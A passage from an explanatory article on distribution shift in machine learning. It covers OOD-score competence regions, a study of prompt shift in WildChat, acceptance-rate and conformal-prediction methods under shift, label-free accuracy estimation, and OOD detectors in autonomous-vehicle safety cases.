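| k-NN | 11 | 66% | 32 | 37% |
| ViM | 9 | 66% | 28 | 41% |
| Largest logit | 9 | 80% | 5 | 85% |
| MSP | 7 | 84% | 4 | 85% |
| Mahalanobis | 1 | 80% | 5 | 62% |

Accuracy generally fell as the researchers loosened the threshold, so the scores tracked errors on unfamiliar domains. But with k-NN as the score, a threshold meant to flag 5% of images flagged 63% of those from a new wildlife camera, and accuracy on the accepted images was still 8 points below the model's accuracy on familiar locations. With MSP, the gap was 38 points. All measured figures are medians.

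The gains are hard to compare because the acceptance rates differ. When Müller and colleagues plotted accuracy against acceptance rate, ViM and the largest logit had similar curves on both collections. This suggests that much of ViM's advantage at the fixed threshold came from rejecting more images. k-NN and MSP both gained 4 points on a third collection, SVIRO, but MSP accepted 60% of the images and k-NN only 28%.

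The scores differed more clearly when the researchers added images of unknown classes, up to a quarter of the test data, and ViM's gain grew more than that of the logit-based scores. Classifiers designed to cope with new domains were no more accurate in their competence regions than ordinary ones.

### User prompts and language-model performance

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, asked a similar question about whole datasets of prompts. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. After keeping only the first prompt and response of each English conversation and removing duplicate prompts, they had 479,000 pairs. They divided the data in three ways:

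- **Time.** Twelve periods with equal numbers of prompts gave 64 combinations of earlier training data and later test prompts.
- **User group.** Eight groups, based on when users first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, gave 56 combinations.
- **Place.** Nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo, gave 72 combinations.

The researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on 27 training sets, making 81 models. For each combination, they compared a model trained on the shifted data with an "oracle" model trained on data from the same source as the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better response to each of 100 prompts. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won.

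They measured the shift in four ways. MAUVE groups prompts by their embeddings and uses KL divergences to compare how often each group occurs in the training and new prompts, with 1 meaning no difference. The Δ-score is the probability that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt, so 0.5 means no shift. Perplexity measures how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts the new prompts, and BLEU measures the overlap in words and short phrases between the two sets.

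| | Time | User group | Place | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (lower means more shift) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Δ-score (lower means more shift) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity (higher means more shift) | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| BLEU (lower means more shift) | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Loss rate | 44% | 87% | 88% | not reported |
| Win rate | 37% | 2% | 1% | not reported |

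(The perplexity figures must have been rescaled, because perplexity cannot be below 1.) Perplexity was the worst measure for distinguishing the shifts, and different user groups even scored as slightly more alike than random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that most prompts have low perplexity because of the models' extensive pre-training.

Within each type of shift, larger shifts tended to go with worse performance. As the gap between training and test periods grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate rose. A model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on Californian ones had a MAUVE of 0.54, unusually high for a pair of places, and a loss rate of 77%, compared with an average of 88%. The paper describes shift and loss rate as "frequently correlated" across groups and places, but it gives no correlation coefficient for any of the four measures, so it doesn't establish which one best predicts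 the loss of performance.

The measures fail to predict the differences between types of shift. All four give user groups lower shift scores than time periods, yet the loss rate is twice as high for user groups. The design of the oracle may explain this. For time, the oracle trained on all periods up to and including the test period, so its data overlapped in time with the other model's data. For user groups and places, it trained only on the group or place under test.

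The average loss rate of 73% is how often the judge preferred the oracle, even by a small margin, not how much worse the models became. In the time comparisons, a loss rate of 44% and a win rate of 37% indicate a modest disadvantage, since two equally good models with the same share of ties would each win about 41%.

The much larger deficits for user groups and places were similar for all three base models. Some of the gap between user groups may arise because high-volume users often sent the same template with small changes. Removing exact duplicates would still leave these near-copies in both the oracle's training data and the test prompts.

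MAUVE also cannot distinguish a rare-to-common shift from its reverse, because swapping the two datasets doesn't change its value. The Δ-score can at least partly distinguish them, since it would rise above 0.5 if users began sending mainly the most typical kinds of training prompt.

### Testing a batch by its acceptance rate

A fall in the acceptance rate can reveal a shift without labels. Suppose a confidence threshold accepts 90% of ID inputs but only 86% of the next 1,000 inputs. The standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, so the shortfall is more than four standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. In a batch of 100, the same shortfall would be only 1.3 standard errors.

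Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2023), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a version of this test with ten thresholds:

1. Choose ten target acceptance rates and find a confidence threshold for each, using unlabelled ID data. They base confidence on the entropy of the model's prediction.
2. Calculate a lower limit for each threshold's true acceptance rate on ID data. If a threshold accepts 900 of 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 87%.
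3. For each new batch, find the acceptance rates that fall below their limits and average the shortfalls over the ten thresholds.
4. Use a t-test to decide whether the average is significantly above zero.

After the first two steps, the method needs only the ten thresholds and limits. The computation needed to check a batch therefore doesn't depend on the size of the original dataset, and the researchers report computing times about 100,000 times shorter than with the best earlier method. They tested it on ImageNet with shifts ranging from simple noise to adversarial examples (images altered to mislead a model), and report that it detected them at least as well as earlier methods did.

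Each input contributes to all ten comparisons, so the values in the t-test are not independent and its result calls for some caution. A team can check the actual false alarm rate by running the test on batches of held-out ID data.

This test is better suited to finding dangerous shifts than alarms based on symmetric divergences, because it is not triggered by a shift towards inputs on which the model is more confident. In the earlier example of two overlapping classes, an MSP threshold rejected far more inputs when the rare class became common, but no more in the reverse case. However, if a model confidently misdiagnoses infants, the acceptance rate may not fall when more infants arrive. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also describe an upper limit, which could be used to detect a suspicious rise in confidence.

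### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction uses a threshold to decide which answers to include in a prediction set. It first calculates a score for each labelled calibration example, such as 1 minus the model's probability for the correct label. The threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. A new input's prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution, the set includes the correct label at least 90% of the time.

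This guarantee can fail when a rare group becomes common. In the earlier example, interval coverage was 90% overall but only 50% for a group that made up 1% of patients. If that group grows to half of the deployment patients, overall interval coverage falls to about 70%. The reverse shift tends to raise interval coverage. Suppose adults and children are equally common, with interval coverage of 98% for adults and 82% for children. If children fall to 1% of patients, overall interval coverage rises from 90% to almost 98%.

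Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, measured the loss on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with distortions such as noise and fog at five levels of severity. The table gives interval coverage, for which the target was 90%, with the average number of labels per set, out of 1,000, in brackets.

| Calibration | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
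|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79% (3) | 59% (3) | 30% (3) |
| Weights from estimated density ratios | 84% (5) | 72% (13) | 48% (29) |
| Correia and Louizos's weights | 95% (29) | 94% (123) | 84% (266) |
| Optimal correction, for reference | 90% (11) | 90% (80) | 90% (339) |

Without correction, the sets stayed small as interval coverage fell sharply, so their size did not indicate the drop. At severity 5, even the optimal correction needed sets averaging 339 labels to reach the target, which are valid but of little practical use.

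The standard correction for covariate shift gives each calibration example an importance weight and sets the threshold so that 90% of the total weight lies at or below it. If children rise from 1% to 50% of patients, the ten images of children among 1,000 calibration images carry half the total weight, or 5% each, so the scores of just two of them can determine the threshold. The true weights are density ratios, which are also hard to estimate for images, and this helps explain why the estimated weights recovered so little.

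Correia and Louizos instead choose the weights using 300 labelled calibration examples and 300 unlabelled deployment inputs. They don't know a deployment input's correct label, but that label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of the possible labels. These extremes give an upper limit on the average loss of interval coverage across all targets, and they choose weights that reduce this limit.

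The range between the extremes is wide when there are many labels. The version in the table uses a narrower range, from the scores of labels drawn according to the model's probabilities to those of labels drawn at random. This range isn't guaranteed to contain the true distribution of scores, but it did in most of the cases the researchers examined. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with natural shifts, this version raised interval coverage from 80% to 88%.

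Correia and Louizos's correction also kept interval coverage at about 85% at severity 5 when class frequencies changed. The coverage of a competing method, which enlarges the sets when predictions are uncertain, fell from 86% to 31%. But if there is little or no shift, the correction can do worse than ordinary calibration, so Correia and Louizos recommend testing for a shift first.

### Worst-case bounds

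Another repair prepares for any shift up to a chosen size. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, derive the lowest interval coverage possible for a given divergence between the two distributions. In terms of R, the average density ratio over deployment inputs, their formula for the chi-squared divergence becomes

lowest interval coverage = β − √[(R − 1) × β(1 − β)],

where β is the target and negative results count as zero. This ignores a small sampling error and assumes covariate shift. If answers can also change, R must be the density ratio of inputs and answers together.

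| R | Lowest interval coverage with a 90% target | Target needed to guarantee 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 87% | 92.6% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 99.2% |

The worst shift adds weight only to inputs whose sets miss the correct answer. When R is 2, those inputs become four times as common, rising from 10% to 40% of the total, while the rest fall from 90% to 60%. The average density ratio is then 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 2.

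The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, which can be far below the actual coverage when a shift is harmless. If children fall from 50% to 1% of patients, R is 1.96 and the guarantee is only 61%, even though interval coverage rose in the example above. If they rise from 1% to 50%, R is 25.25 and there is no guarantee. The user also has to choose R before seeing the shift. Cauchois and colleagues estimate a plausible shift size from the available data, but they describe this part of their method as heuristic.

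### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital may want to know a model's accuracy on new patients before anyone has confirmed their diagnoses. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence on the new inputs. If its confidence is accurate, an average of 85% means about 85% of its predictions are correct. But when the new patients differ from those in the training data, the model can remain confident while its accuracy falls.

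Error rates by score band can also be used to estimate the overall error rate in deployment. Suppose the model errs on 2% of inputs in the lowest band, 10% in the middle band and 40% in the highest. If the three bands contain 80%, 15% and 5% of ID inputs, the error rate on ID inputs is 5.1%. If they contain 50%, 30% and 20% of deployment inputs, the estimated error rate in deployment is 12%. This estimate assumes that inputs with the same score have the same error rate in both settings.

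Müller and colleagues tested this assumption by learning the relation between score and error from ID data, then accepting only inputs whose estimated chance of error was no higher than the model's average ID error rate. If the relation held in the new domains, accuracy on the accepted inputs would be at least as high as on ID data. With ViM, it was in most of the domains, but acceptance rates were low. Using the largest logit as the score led to more accepted images, but their accuracy was often lower than on ID data, for example on the wildlife cameras.

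Comparing two models gives a lower limit on error without this assumption. If they give different answers to 20% of inputs and each input has one correct answer, at least one model is wrong on each of those inputs. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 20%, so at least one model has an error rate of 10% or more. Agreement doesn't give an upper limit, because both models can make the same mistake.

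No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs alone under every kind of shift. A new definition of an enlarged heart, for example, changes the model's accuracy but not the X-rays, so the estimate stays the same. Correia and Louizos's wider range avoids this problem by allowing for every possible label, but as a result it often gives little information about the actual loss.

### Tests for harmful shift

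A standard drift test checks whether P and Q differ, while a test for harmful shift checks whether the model's error rate has risen above an acceptable level. Testing for harmful shift is straightforward with labels. Suppose the acceptable error rate is 5% and the model gets 20 of 200 randomly chosen deployment inputs wrong. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 20 or more errors would be about 0.3%, so the hospital has strong evidence of harm. If the input frequencies change greatly but the model makes only nine errors on 200 inputs, the drift may need no response.

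Detecting a small increase in the error rate takes many labels. The hospital would need about 3,100 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6% in a one-sided test at the 5% level. It would also need to check important groups separately, because a large rise in errors among infants may barely affect the overall rate.

Without labels, a test has to rely on something that usually changes with error, such as confidence. The acceptance-rate test can therefore give an early warning, which a labelled sample can then check. The relation between confidence and error needs testing on left-out groups first, and periodic labelled samples are still necessary to catch mistakes made with high confidence.

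### OOD detectors in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. For an autonomous vehicle, these conditions include its operational design domain, such as the roads and weather it is designed for. Hodge and colleagues describe what a safety case requires of an OOD detector, from design to operation.

At the design stage, engineers should set a measurable target, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. They also need to plan what happens when the detector flags an input, because handing control to a person or a backup system affects the design of the whole vehicle.

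The training data should cover the operational design domain and have accurate labels. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 detection methods in which label errors clearly reduced performance, and many methods could not distinguish misclassified in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs. Independent testers should then verify the system, and the release criteria can include how often and how accurately the detector recognises OOD inputs. If the testers find poorly covered conditions, engineers can collect more data or narrow the domain in which the vehicle may operate.

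During operation, the monitor has to detect both single unusual inputs and changes across many inputs. These changes can be sudden, such as a lighting failure in a robot's warehouse, or slow, such as plants growing around a farm robot. If engineers retrain the model in response, they may also have to retrain the detector and update the safety case.

A detector that uses the model's own features is efficient, but its performance is closely tied to the model's. A separate detector can provide an independent check but requires running a second algorithm.

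Hodge and colleagues warn against treating detection accuracy as a measure of safety. A vehicle can handle an unfamiliar scene safely or make a dangerous mistake in a familiar one. Even a detector that is right 99% of the time may fail too often. If it checks ten images a second, it will fail an average of six times a minute.

At the same rate of ten images a second, a threshold that flags 5% of ID images produces about 30 false alarms a minute. Braking hard at each one would be dangerous in itself, so engineers would need a milder first response or a rule that combines evidence from several images.
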